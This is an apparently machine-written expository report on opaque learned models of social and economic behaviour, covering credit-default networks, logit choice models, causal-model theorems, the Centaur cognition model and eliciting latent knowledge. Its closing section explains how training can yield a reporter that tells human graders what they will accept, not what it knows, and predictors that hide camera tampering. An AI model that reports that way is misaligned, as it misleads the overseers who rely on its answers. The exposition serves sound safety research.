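# Opaque machine-learned models of social and economic behaviour

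## What a learned model of behaviour is and what makes it opaque

Banks, retailers, insurers and political campaigns use machine learning to predict whether people will repay a loan, cancel a subscription or turn out to vote. Training adjusts the system that makes these predictions, called a predictor, many times until its outputs fit records of past behaviour. Nobody has to supply a theory of why people act as they do, but the predictor may still learn a good deal about why, in a form that its operators (the people or organisations that train, run or rely on it) cannot read.

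Suppose a lender has records of several million past customers, showing their salaries, spending on rent and groceries, late fees, and whether those who borrowed repaid their loans. The lender trains a neural network on these records to predict default, and its forecasts for new applicants are better than those of the scorecard it replaced. But neither the managers nor the engineers who built the network can say what it has learned from the records.

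Real lenders already work roughly this way. Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *Your Spending Needs Attention*, describe nuFormer, a network that the digital bank Nubank uses to predict credit default. The engineers turn each transaction into a short string of symbols: one for money in or out, one of 21 symbols for the amount's size, one each for month, day and weekday, and then the text of the description. The network first learns to predict the next symbol in customers' histories, much as a language model learns to predict the next word, and the engineers then tune it on data about who defaulted. Analysts in the industry usually invent summary features by hand and fit a simpler model to them, a pipeline that Braithwaite and colleagues call "relatively interpretable". The network still takes in some conventional features like these, but it replaces much of the hand work with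 a learned summary of each customer, a list of unlabelled numbers.

The gain was a small one, a 1.25% relative improvement in AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer). The model used no new source of data, so the extra signal must have come from histories the bank already had. Nubank deployed the model to over 100 million customers. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting business cash flow, lists several similar models, including PRAGMA, which its developers trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users and adapted to credit scoring and fraud detection.

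### Weights, loss and held-out data

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums and passes them on. The weights start random, and training changes them to reduce a single number, the loss, which here measures how far predictions are from what happened. If the network gives a borrower a probability *p* of default, a common loss is −log *p* when the borrower defaults and −log(1 − *p*) when the borrower repays. With *p* at 0.2, the loss is 0.22 for repayment and 1.61 for default. The training program averages the loss over many borrowers, changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats.

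Training does not favour weights that stand for something a person could name. An engineer could shuffle the ten units of a small layer into any of 3.6 million orders, moving their weights with them, without changing any prediction.

A flexible network can also reach a low loss by memorising its examples. To check for this, the lender trains the network without some customers' records, then measures the loss on them. A low loss on this held-out data means the network has learned something that applies to other customers from the same population.

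A *behavioural model* is whatever a predictor has encoded about regularities in what people do and uses to predict it. Information that is in the weights but isn't used for prediction does not count. A network that tracks something like job loss has a behavioural model, and so does one that encodes only that missed payments tend to follow when salary deposits stop. Whether training tends to produce models of the first, richer kind is an empirical question.

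### Models that somebody wrote down

Economists and psychologists also fit models of behaviour to data. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, distinguishes these models from machine-learned ones by the set of candidate rules that the fitting procedure searches. In machine learning the set is enormous, chosen because it can approximate almost any relationship and because computers can search it efficiently. An economist starts from a small set in which every candidate has a structure that somebody chose for a reason, so the rule that fits best will have that structure too.

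A standard example is the logit model of choice, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed for decisions between separate options. McFadden (2000), in *Economic Choices*, his Nobel lecture, recalls that economists had earlier applied their theory to whole markets, as if one representative person did all the choosing. His own approach began with individuals. Say a commuter can drive or take the bus, and the only thing the analyst records is travel time *T*. The probability of driving is then

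$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{e^{\beta T_{\text{car}}}}{e^{\beta T_{\text{car}}} + e^{\beta T_{\text{bus}}}}$$

The single parameter β is the weight that people give to a minute of travel, and it should be negative. If β is −0.1, and the car takes 20 minutes and the bus takes 30, the model gives driving a probability of 73%. If the bus becomes ten minutes faster, that probability falls to 50%. Someone who thinks −0.1 is wrong can collect evidence to test it.

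Because the parameter applies to minutes rather than to the bus itself, the model can also make predictions about services that do not exist yet. McFadden explains in ACCESS Magazine that in 1971 he aimed to forecast how individual travellers would respond to policies such as a changed bus route. Econlib reports that before the Bay Area's rapid transit system opened, his model predicted it would carry 6.3% of travellers, while the official forecast was 15%. The actual share was much closer to his prediction. A planner could have examined McFadden's coefficients to see which of them produced the gap between the two forecasts.

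An analyst can also tell from the formula where it will fail. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the textbook example. Car and bus take equally long, so each gets a probability of 1/2. If some of the buses are red and the others blue, and the analyst enters them as separate options, the formula gives each of the three options 1/3. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus just because the buses come in two colours. This happens because the ratio between two options' probabilities in a logit model never depends on what other options are available, an assumption that TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* calls too strong in many cases. According to the manual of the statistics package Stata, the assumption holds if the factors the analyst left out vary independently from one option to the next. Red and blue buses share nearly all of those factors,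 such as crowding, so the condition isn't met.

Anyone can work this out by hand before seeing any data. Liang makes a similar point about a one-parameter model of how people value gambles, which cannot represent a person who misjudges probabilities, whatever value its parameter takes. Readable models can still be false, but people can find their mistakes. The lender's old scorecard was readable, with a dozen named inputs and a coefficient for each. The network that replaced it comes with no comparable list of what it rules out.

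A lookup of past cases is the opposite extreme from a theory. It finds the earlier customers who match the applicant and reports how many of them defaulted. Liang notes that with enough observations of each distinct case, a lookup table comes close to the best accuracy any rule could achieve. An experimenter can meet that condition by offering the same gamble to hundreds of people, but a lender can't, because practically every applicant is a new case. In nuFormer's encoding, a single transaction can take over 100,000 forms, not counting its description, and two transactions can take over ten billion. The lender could look for similar customers instead of identical ones, but someone would have to decide what counts as similar, which is much of what the network learns. Networks also memorise some of their examples, so the line between a network and a lookup table is blurry. This is another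 reason to test on held-out data.

### What "opaque" means

In a 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three of the reasons people call a model opaque. The first is secrecy, as when a rejected applicant cannot see the lender's network because the lender will not show it. The second is lack of technical skill, since the loan officer might have the code open and not understand it. The third is that the model is too complex even for experts to understand, including the lender's own engineers, who have every weight and can read code. Disclosure would solve the first problem and training the second, but neither would help the engineers. From here on, this report deals only with the third kind of opacity.

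Philosophers had been debating a similar idea for years in connection with computer simulations. In 2009, Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The opacity is essential if the person could never know them all because of the kind of creature they are. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) examines this definition at length.

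Beisbart objects that it is unclear what the elements of the process are. If we divide the process coarsely ("a history goes in, 0.2 comes out"), it has few elements, all easy to know, so it is not opaque. If we divide it finely, down to single multiplications, there are far too many elements to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. He then considers a repair by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, under which a computation is, in effect, opaque when nobody can check by hand that it is correct. Beisbart finds this too narrow even for simulations, and it seems to miss almost all of the problem with the lender's network. A climate simulation runs correctly if it solves the equations scientists wrote down, but nobody wrote down equations of loan default for the network to solve. A second computer could confirm every multiplication behind an applicant's score, and the lender would still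 not know why the score was 0.2.

Beisbart instead proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This fits the lender much better. So a model is opaque, in the sense used here, when its operators cannot understand it from its inner workings even though those workings are fully available to them. Opacity comes in degrees and can change as tools for reading networks improve, though how far it can change is disputed. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tracing all opacity to the limits of the observer and argues that some of the opacity of machine learning has other sources. If he is right, cleverer or more patient engineers could not remove all of it.

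### Why behaviour may be harder to read than physics

Networks that predict physical systems are opaque too. Liang recounts an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned it on a small set of problems that required Newtonian mechanics, it extrapolated badly, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to its training data rather than the law behind the orbits. The researchers could discover this because Newton's law of gravitation is simple and they already knew it.

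Nobody has a one-line law of loan default, and there may not be one. The evidence on this from economics is mixed. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, whose work Liang reviews, measure how much of the predictable part of behaviour a theory captures:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{best achievable error}}$$

If naive guessing has an error of 10, the best possible rule an error of 6 and the theory an error of 7, the theory is 75% complete. Short theories are nearly complete in some laboratory tasks, such as predicting what people will accept in place of a simple two-outcome gamble, or how often they cooperate on average in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Compact laws of behaviour may therefore be possible. But the success with gambles is less impressive because the proposed theory, a popular version of prospect theory, is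 so flexible. It fits the gambles very well but scores only 0.28 for restrictiveness, on a scale where zero means that a theory could have fitted any pattern. In other tasks, such as predicting people's first moves in an unfamiliar game, existing theories are much less accurate than machine learning.

When prediction does improve, it is often because a model combines many small regularities. In another study that Liang covers, Ori Plonsky and colleagues predicted laboratory choices between pairs of gambles. Adding 13 features from the psychological literature, such as measures of regret and whether only losses were possible, to a model that already used the obvious statistics cut the error by a further 37%. The regularities also seem to be specific to their setting. Liang and her co-authors found that flexible algorithms predicted risk-taking better than economic models within one setting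 but worse when applied to another.

Some relevant facts are not in any record. A lender cannot observe whether a borrower means to repay, only traces of that intention. *CADENCE* reports that PRAGMA was only modestly better at predicting whether a subscription payment would recur the following month, and that making the network a hundred times larger hardly helped. This may be because the outcome depended on the customer's intention to cancel, which was not in the data, though simple methods may also have already done well on this task. Borrowers, unlike planets, can also react to the model. If they learn that the lender marks down people who pay betting sites, some will start betting in cash.

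So there is reason to expect that someone who examined the inside of the lender's network would find no short summary there, and would have trouble recognising a correct one if it existed. This argument is about what the network contains and does not rest on any measurement of how hard two networks are to read. It may well be wrong for narrow, stable kinds of behaviour.

### Some hard cases

Size alone can make a model opaque. Suppose the lender had used 4,000 if-then rules instead of the network, and the first rule that matched an applicant decided the outcome. Nobody could keep the whole list in mind, but an employee could find the rule that led to a rejection and read it out, so individual decisions would hardly be opaque. If every matching rule instead added or subtracted a few points, an applicant's score might depend on 900 small contributions, each easy to understand but too small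 to explain much of the score.

Liang retells a medical case from Rich Caruana and colleagues that shows the value of readable rules. The researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the most accurate was a neural network. A rule-based model trained for the same task had classed patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. But a hospital that used the rule to choose which patients to treat as outpatients would have put those with asthma in danger. The researchers caught the rule because they could read it. They could not tell what similar patterns the neural network contained, so they chose a simpler statistical model instead.

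A branch manager's hunch about an applicant is opaque as well. Crooked Timber (2026), a group blog by academics, points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in this sense, and sometimes to themselves. The cause is partly different, because nobody has a stored copy of the manager's neurons to inspect, so the first obstacle is access. United Nations University adds that people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal it and, with persistence, get it overturned, whereas an algorithm can make millions of decisions a day, too many to challenge in this way. This seems right about scale, but questioning the manager may not reveal much about where the hunch came from, because people can produce reasons after the fact.

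A market price is harder to classify. When investors trade bonds backed by the lender's loans, the price reflects what many of them expect about default, and no single trader could explain how it came about. Crooked Timber's account covers such prices, since it allows the opaque process to be social as well as computational. But a price is not a behavioural model in the sense used here, because no one trained it to reduce a loss and its workings are spread across thousands of people. The lender's network is stored in one file, so its engineers can copy it, run it again on the same applicant with one late fee removed, and see how the score changes.

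## Whether training for prediction produces a model of people

Training for prediction is argued to produce a model of people because much of what they do depends on circumstances and intentions that don't appear explicitly in any record. A predictor that tracks these hidden states will make smaller errors than one that doesn't, and training keeps whatever reduces the errors. So a network trained on enough data about behaviour should end up with a model of the people who produced the data, including states that nobody labelled.

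Suppose half of the lender's borrowers are in financial distress and default 20% of the time, while the other half default 2% of the time. The records have no column for distress. If the network cannot tell the groups apart, its best option is to give everyone the overall rate of 11%, and its average loss is

$$-0.11\ln 0.11 - 0.89\ln 0.89 = 0.347$$

If the network can tell distressed borrowers from the rest, it gives 20% to the distressed borrowers and 2% to the others. The loss is then 0.500 for the first group and 0.098 for the second, which averages to 0.299. Training therefore favours weights that separate the groups, even though nobody told the engineers or the network that distress matters.

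The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish how much of a hidden state shows up in the records, how finely a network has to distinguish between states, or whether it will learn to do so in training.

### How much the records reveal

The network has only the records, so it can use distress to lower its loss only through the traces distress leaves there. Suppose the only trace is that salary deposits stop, which happens to 80% of distressed borrowers and 20% of the others. Borrowers with this sign default 16.4% of the time and those without it 5.6%. Using the sign lowers the network's loss to 0.331, about a third of the way to 0.299, the loss if distress were known. Lowering the loss further takes more signs, such as late rent and smaller grocery bills, and the best way to use them is to combine them into something like a probability of distress.

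In this example a good forecast even gives the probability of distress away. If the history matters for default only because of what it reveals about distress, and *q* is the probability that a borrower is distressed, then the best forecast of default is

$$p = 0.02 + 0.18q$$

Anyone who knows the two default rates can calculate *q* from *p*. For instance, a forecast of 11% means a 50% chance of distress.

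This works only because the example has a single hidden state. Suppose some borrowers have plenty of money but are careless about payments, and they also default 20% of the time. The best default forecast is the same for careless and distressed borrowers, so separating them doesn't reduce the training loss on default. The difference might matter a lot to the lender, since a payment reminder would help a careless borrower but not a distressed one. Separating them is more likely to reduce the loss if the network also learns to predict customers' next transactions, as Nubank's does, because careless borrowers still eat in restaurants. The range of things a network has to predict therefore affects how detailed its behavioural model needs to be.

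Evidence from real lives suggests that even detailed data often contain only weak signals of how people's lives will turn out. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues asked researchers to predict outcomes for families in a long-running American study when the children were 15. The 160 teams had thousands of variables on each of about 4,000 families, collected since the child's birth. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and only about 5% for outcomes such as eviction or a parent losing a job. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

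These outcomes surely had causes, but either the surveys had recorded little about those causes or 4,000 families were too few to learn the patterns from. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the outcomes had been so hard to predict. They concluded in 2024 that researchers should expect a good deal of unpredictability in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

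More detailed records do help with some outcomes. Also in 2024, Germans Savcisens, Sune Lehmann and colleagues published life2vec, a network trained on Danish registers that list people's diagnoses, jobs, incomes and changes of address day by day. It predicted early death and some answers to a personality questionnaire better than earlier methods did. The network also gave similar events similar internal codes. This is some evidence that it learned structure, but events can get similar codes because similar things follow them, without the network encoding why. The banking models are weaker evidence still. Nubank's network improved only slightly on the older pipeline, and a gain of that size could come from a better estimate of distress or from thousands of small spending patterns that are not caused by any such state.

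### What training finds

Training can also miss distinctions that would lower the loss, because some would lower it too little to matter. If only 1% of borrowers were distressed, with the same default rates as before, telling them apart from other borrowers would lower the average loss by about 0.003 instead of nearly 0.05. The network might never learn the distinction, or might learn it badly from so few cases. This is a problem for a lender, which may most need to know about rare states, such as being the victim of fraud.

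A model can also learn a shortcut during training. If most of the distressed borrowers in the records lost their jobs when one factory closed, the factory's name in the salary line would identify them almost as well as a general estimate of distress, and would be far easier to learn. Testing the model on held-out customers from the same years would not reveal the shortcut, because many of them would have worked at the factory too.

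Even a network that used no shortcuts and had unlimited data could fail to learn what causes what. Late fees and default go together in the lender's records. The fees may push people into default, or financial trouble may cause both. A network could learn exactly how often fees and default occur together and predict equally well under either explanation.

### A theorem about robust agents

A mathematical result might seem to fill this gap. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes a decision based on what it observes and receives a payoff. A default predictor is an agent in this sense, since its forecast is the decision and its negative loss is the payoff.

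The environment is a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The changes are interventions on this graph. Each one alters a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the others, for example by setting every salary to zero or adding $100 to every rent. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. The agent learns which change has occurred but gets no further training. Its regret, δ, is the payoff it loses by not following the best possible policy:

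$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{best policy}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{agent's policy}]$$

If the regret is zero under every mixture of these interventions, then in almost all environments the agent's decisions determine the whole causal graph behind the payoff, including all its probabilities. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely outcomes vary but never which decision is best. If the regret is small but nonzero, the decisions determine an approximate graph. The errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing.

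The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. In a simplified version, suppose the lender should approve a loan whenever the chance of default is below 10%, and we want to know how often a certain applicant would default if late fees doubled. We ask for the agent's decision in a world where fees double with probability *m* and otherwise an intervention forces everyone to repay. The chance of default is then *m* times the unknown rate, so if the agent switches from approving to rejecting at *m* = 0.5, the unknown rate must be 20%. Richens and Everitt recover the entire graph by asking enough such questions about every variable.

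Their theorem covers prediction tasks, but it does not apply to the lender's network because nobody has shown that the network has low regret under these interventions. Its engineers trained and tested it on one population of customers, in which nobody intervened on salaries or fees. A network could have the lowest possible loss in that population and still fail badly once fees doubled. Richens and Everitt note that data on two correlated variables generally cannot reveal which one causes the other without further assumptions or an intervention. They add that no amount of training can produce a causal model that the training data do not determine.

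The follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), supports the same conclusion. It proves that an optimal agent that maximizes only its immediate payoff does not need to learn how its actions change the state of the world. The lender's network similarly makes one forecast per applicant and never has to plan.

A bank with customers in many countries and records spanning recessions and several fee changes would come closer to meeting the theorem's condition. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with a smaller set of changes to have learned some causal knowledge too, but less. Here "learned" means that someone could reconstruct the causal graph from the agent's decisions. The theorem places no condition on how the weights store that information, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still be opaque to anyone who examined its weights.

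### Good orbits and bad physics

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that a model can predict extremely well without the theory a scientist would use. The researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems held out of training, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

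The researchers then tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics or something else that gave the same orbits. Their test relied on inductive bias, every learner's tendency to extrapolate from a few examples in some ways rather than others. Someone who understands gravity will generalise from a few measurements in ways that depend on mass, distance and velocity, and a network that has learned the same theory should too.

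The test is easiest to follow for the board game Othello, where the true state is the position on the board and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers assign each position a random label, 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network on a small set of games with these labels and see what labels it gives to other games. They repeat this many times, each time with a fresh copy and new random labels. They then check whether two games that reach the same position get the same label, and whether games that reach different positions tend to get different ones. The second check is needed because a network that gave every game the same label would pass the first. They don't score accuracy because the labels are random, so a position outside the small set has no correct label.

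For the planets, the labels were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often produced similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state. When the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical formula that changed with each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that took the true states as input.

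The simulated data may explain part of this failure. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around the sun, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. The positions therefore contained very little information about the planets' masses, and encoding the masses would hardly have helped the network predict the paths, although the force depends on them. This can't explain the whole failure, because distance does affect the path, and three of the five formulas left out distance as well.

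The Othello results show more clearly what the networks learned instead. A transformer trained on 20 million games nearly always proposed legal moves. But on the test with random labels, it was no better than an untrained network at treating games with the same position alike, and worse at telling different positions apart. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves because training had only required them to predict the next move. Similarly, training a network only to predict default does not require it to separate careless borrowers from distressed ones.

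Other work on Othello is more favourable. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside a network trained to predict legal moves. The network was using this representation, since editing it changed the network's predictions to match the edited board, even when that board could not have come up in training.

The two findings can both be true. A network may use a partial picture of the board to choose its next move and still not use that picture when someone fine-tunes it for a different task. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may find an easier way to fit a small set of labels. Li's experiment is more relevant to whether a behavioural model exists at all, because it tests what the network uses to make its predictions. Vafa's test matters more to anyone hoping to reuse the model for a new purpose. Neither is easy to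 repeat on the lender's network, because nobody has a list of the true states of borrowers.

### Centaur

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to get a general model of people from prediction alone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, and built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B. They also compiled a dataset called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments on topics including gambling, memory, learning and planning, and rewrote every session as plain text. In these experiments, 60,092 people made more than ten million choices.

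Each text gives the instructions and then describes every trial in order, with the participant's choice and its result. The researchers kept Llama's weights fixed and added new ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained for about five days on a single graphics processor. The loss counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so training adjusted the new weights only to improve those predictions.

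Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had held back. Its average loss per choice was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These losses mean that Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to what the person chose, and the psychologists' models about 57%. Centaur did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

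The comparison may favour Centaur somewhat. The researchers fitted each specialised model with a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur was given each participant's earlier choices and could adjust to a cautious or impulsive person during the session. Training on ordinary text had already brought Llama's score close to those of the psychologists' models. That supports the idea that a network learns something about how people choose by predicting what they write, although Llama's training text may also have included published descriptions of the same experiments.

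A more demanding set of tests used experiments that were not in the training data. In one, people chose between magic carpets in a game that appears in Psych-101 only with a story about spaceships. Centaur's loss was 0.51, and the specialised model's was 0.61. In another, people chose among three options, while the closest training experiment had two, and the losses were 0.42 and 0.98. Centaur also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately left out of Psych-101.

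Centaur also played whole games by itself, with its own choices fed back to it. In the spaceship game, some people repeat whatever paid off last time, while others work out which ship usually flies to which planet and plan accordingly. Centaur's simulated players included both kinds, and mixtures of the two, in proportions similar to those among real players. A system that had learned only the average person's behaviour would not have produced this range of strategies.

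One test checked whether Centaur had learned something specific to people. In an earlier study, participants had played four economic games and tried to predict the moves of another player, which was either a person or an artificial agent with matching overall statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about human players and 35% of the time about artificial ones, and the participants had shown the same pattern. Because the statistics matched, this difference cannot be explained just by how often people choose each move. But Centaur was trained to respond as participants do, so it may have reproduced their difficulty with artificial players without having a separate model of what human players are like.

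### What the critics found

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known. O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* (*Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*) that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Bowers also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. A language model can access everything in its input, so its design doesn't limit its memory the way a person's is limited. Training on Psych-101 evidently didn't teach Centaur to imitate this limit.

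This is a serious problem for anyone using Centaur on a new task, because the task may depend on a human limitation that the training data never brought out. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, makes the broader objection that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough to show whether it reproduces the effects that matter for psychological theory, and that even successful prediction would not amount to an explanation. The last point is right, but it does not count against the claim that training for prediction produces a behavioural model, because such a model can predict well while working quite differently from a mind and explaining nothing to its operators.

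*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested whether Centaur relies on the task at all. On the four tasks where Centaur had done best, Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order always to press the J key. Centaur's predictions got worse each time, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when it had only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

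Some of the three changes are more damaging than others. Without instructions, the text still describes each trial and its result, and a human reader could often work out the game from that. The order to press J is a strange test of a system meant to predict what participants did, because the participants never received the order and the text shows them pressing other keys. A good predictor ought to ignore it.

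The result with only the choices is much harder to explain away. People tend to repeat a choice or alternate in predictable ways, and on two tasks predictions based on these habits alone beat models that used the full details of the experiment. The habits are real regularities in behaviour, so they belong in a behavioural model. But some of Centaur's lead over the specialised models may come from capturing these habits rather than how people weigh rewards and risks.

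Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argued in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that Centaur's special training may not be necessary for results like these. They gave several general-purpose language models a document describing how rewards worked in the spaceship game and had them predict people's choices. The models' losses ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, a little worse than Centaur's 0.51 in the magic-carpet version and better than the specialised model's 0.61.

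Da Pelo and colleagues warn that the comparison is not like for like, because they estimated probabilities from repeated answers, while Binz and colleagues read them directly from the model. One of Da Pelo and colleagues' own checks raises a bigger doubt. When they removed information about the current trial's reward from the document, the losses of the two models they checked rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about what random guessing between two options would give. Participants don't know the reward until after they choose, so if the language models had that information beforehand, we can learn little about Centaur from the comparison.

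The same study gives Centaur a cognitive plausibility score of 0.42 out of 1. Half of the score depends on whether its mechanisms match those that psychologists believe people use in the spaceship game, and on that half Centaur gets only 0.17. It loses points because its weights stay fixed during the game, whereas people learn from each reward, and because it has no explicit record of which ship tends to fly to which planet. Da Pelo and colleagues infer the second point from Centaur producing each choice in a single pass through the network. But its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another, could still contain something equivalent to such a record. To find out, someone would have to look for it there, much as Li and colleagues did for the Othello board.

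Binz and colleagues call Centaur a first step towards a theory of the mind, and their paper includes an example of using it to develop a theory that people can read. They acknowledge that Psych-101 is mostly about learning and decision-making, that its participants come largely from rich Western countries, and that it has little information about their age, personality or social position. A lender's records, by contrast, contain long financial histories of particular people but no controlled experiments. Centaur is therefore good evidence that training for prediction can produce a behavioural model that carries over from one laboratory task to another, but much weaker evidence that a network trained on bank records will represent why a particular customer stops paying.

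## Why a model may not report what it knows

Even if the lender's network represents why a customer stops paying, it takes in her history and outputs only the probability of default. To get anything else, the engineers have to train it to answer questions, and somebody has to mark the answers. The lender can easily mark answers to "Will she default?" by waiting to see, but "Is she hiding a debt?" is much harder to mark, even if the network has encoded the debt and uses it to predict default.

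### Accessible and inaccessible information

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called things a model knows but its operators cannot get at *inaccessible information*. By his definition, operators can access information by checking it directly, using other information they already have. They can also get it by transfer, when the simplest model that correctly answers the questions they can check also happens to answer another question. Whatever they cannot reach by repeating these two steps is inaccessible.

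Christiano's main example is a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say. Her words are accessible, because anyone can compare the prediction with what she says, but her thoughts are inaccessible, even if the model represents them in detail and relies on them for every prediction. Experiments help a little, since a researcher can put Alice in a new situation and check a claim about what she does there, but nobody can check claims about situations they can't create. Christiano also contrasts how senators will vote with the alliances among them. A predictor trained on past votes might well track a private deal between two senators, because the deal explains how they vote. But the voting record doesn't list private deals, so it can't be used to check the model's answers about them.

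Transfer is less certain than checking. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of people extrapolating from a trusted short-term weather forecaster to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. Christiano was unsure whether forecasts would carry over to much longer periods, and he thought it unlikely that a model trained to predict Alice's words would transfer to reporting her thoughts. Something would have to translate the model's internal numbers into a description of what she is thinking, and training the model to predict her words doesn't produce a translator. The formula that turned a forecast of default into a probability of distress was a very simple translator, but only someone who already knew the default rates of both groups could have written it.

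Default becomes accessible to the lender within a year or two. Hidden debts are partly accessible, since some come out in court or when a collector calls, and Christiano treats accessibility as a matter of degree. But the debts that come out are disproportionately those that customers hid badly or stopped repaying. A network that answers correctly about those debts may still answer wrongly about a customer who is quietly repaying her cousin in cash. Her reasons for keeping quiet are even harder to access. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) classes people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so an outsider can generally only infer how probable they are.

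### How training can reward the acceptable answer

The engineers could add a second output to the network, a reporter that uses the network's internal calculations to answer questions about customers in words. They would train it to give correct answers where the lender can check them, and consistent answers that loan officers find plausible everywhere else. They hope to get an honest reporter, one that gives the answer the network's own model makes most probable.

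Christiano's worry is that training may instead produce what he called the instrumental policy, and later writers call an evaluation simulator. It replaces "Is she hiding a debt?" with "Which answer will the loan officer accept?" and answers that. His argument that training might favour this goes roughly as follows:

1. What the officer will accept is accessible. The loss depends on officers' judgements, so training supplies thousands of examples of them.
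2. The predictor already contains knowledge about people, and officers are people. The reporter can reuse this knowledge to work out how they will judge an answer.
3. Swapping one question for another takes little new machinery. An honest reporter needs a translator from internal numbers to statements about debts, which may be far more complicated.
4. The simulator's loss is at least as low as the honest reporter's. When officers can check, it gives the correct answer because that is what they will accept. When they can't, it gives the answer they find most plausible, even if the truth looks wrong.

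*Introduction to inaccessible information* illustrates the last point with a model that predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The prediction is actually based on Bob refusing every third day, but a grader may prefer the explanation that he refuses on cold days and today is cold.

The argument depends on how much the network has learned. Transaction histories contain little about loan officers, so the lender's reporter would have to learn about them mostly from the marks they give its answers. A reporter built on a language model, as Centaur was, would start with much information about how people judge answers. Christiano accepts that a very weak model might do badly as a simulator because it doesn't understand its own loss well enough.

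The argument also assumes that the model has something true to report. Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, imagines people who have machine learning but no theory of gravity. They train a network to predict the planets' positions and then to describe in words what makes the planets move. They cannot check its description against Newton's law, so they train it to write descriptions that they find short and plausible. Flint presumes that the network has discovered Newton's law, because that is the most compact way to predict positions far ahead. A commenter on his essay doubted this, because ancient astronomers had predicted positions in the sky without the law. The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues supports the commenter. This makes the problem worse, because a network that contains no law of gravity could still learn to write one that its graders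 like.

### A diamond and a camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the research problem of how to train a model to report what it knows. Its example is a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People then choose plans whose predicted footage looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce footage that looks good. But to predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering.

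The obvious approach is to train a reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow everything it does, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables whose probabilities depend on one another. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there, while a person's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

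An honest reporter, called the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. A *human simulator*, an evaluation simulator whose grader is a person, uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. Both give the same answers in the easy cases, so they have the same loss and training may produce either. If people label even a few cases wrongly, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

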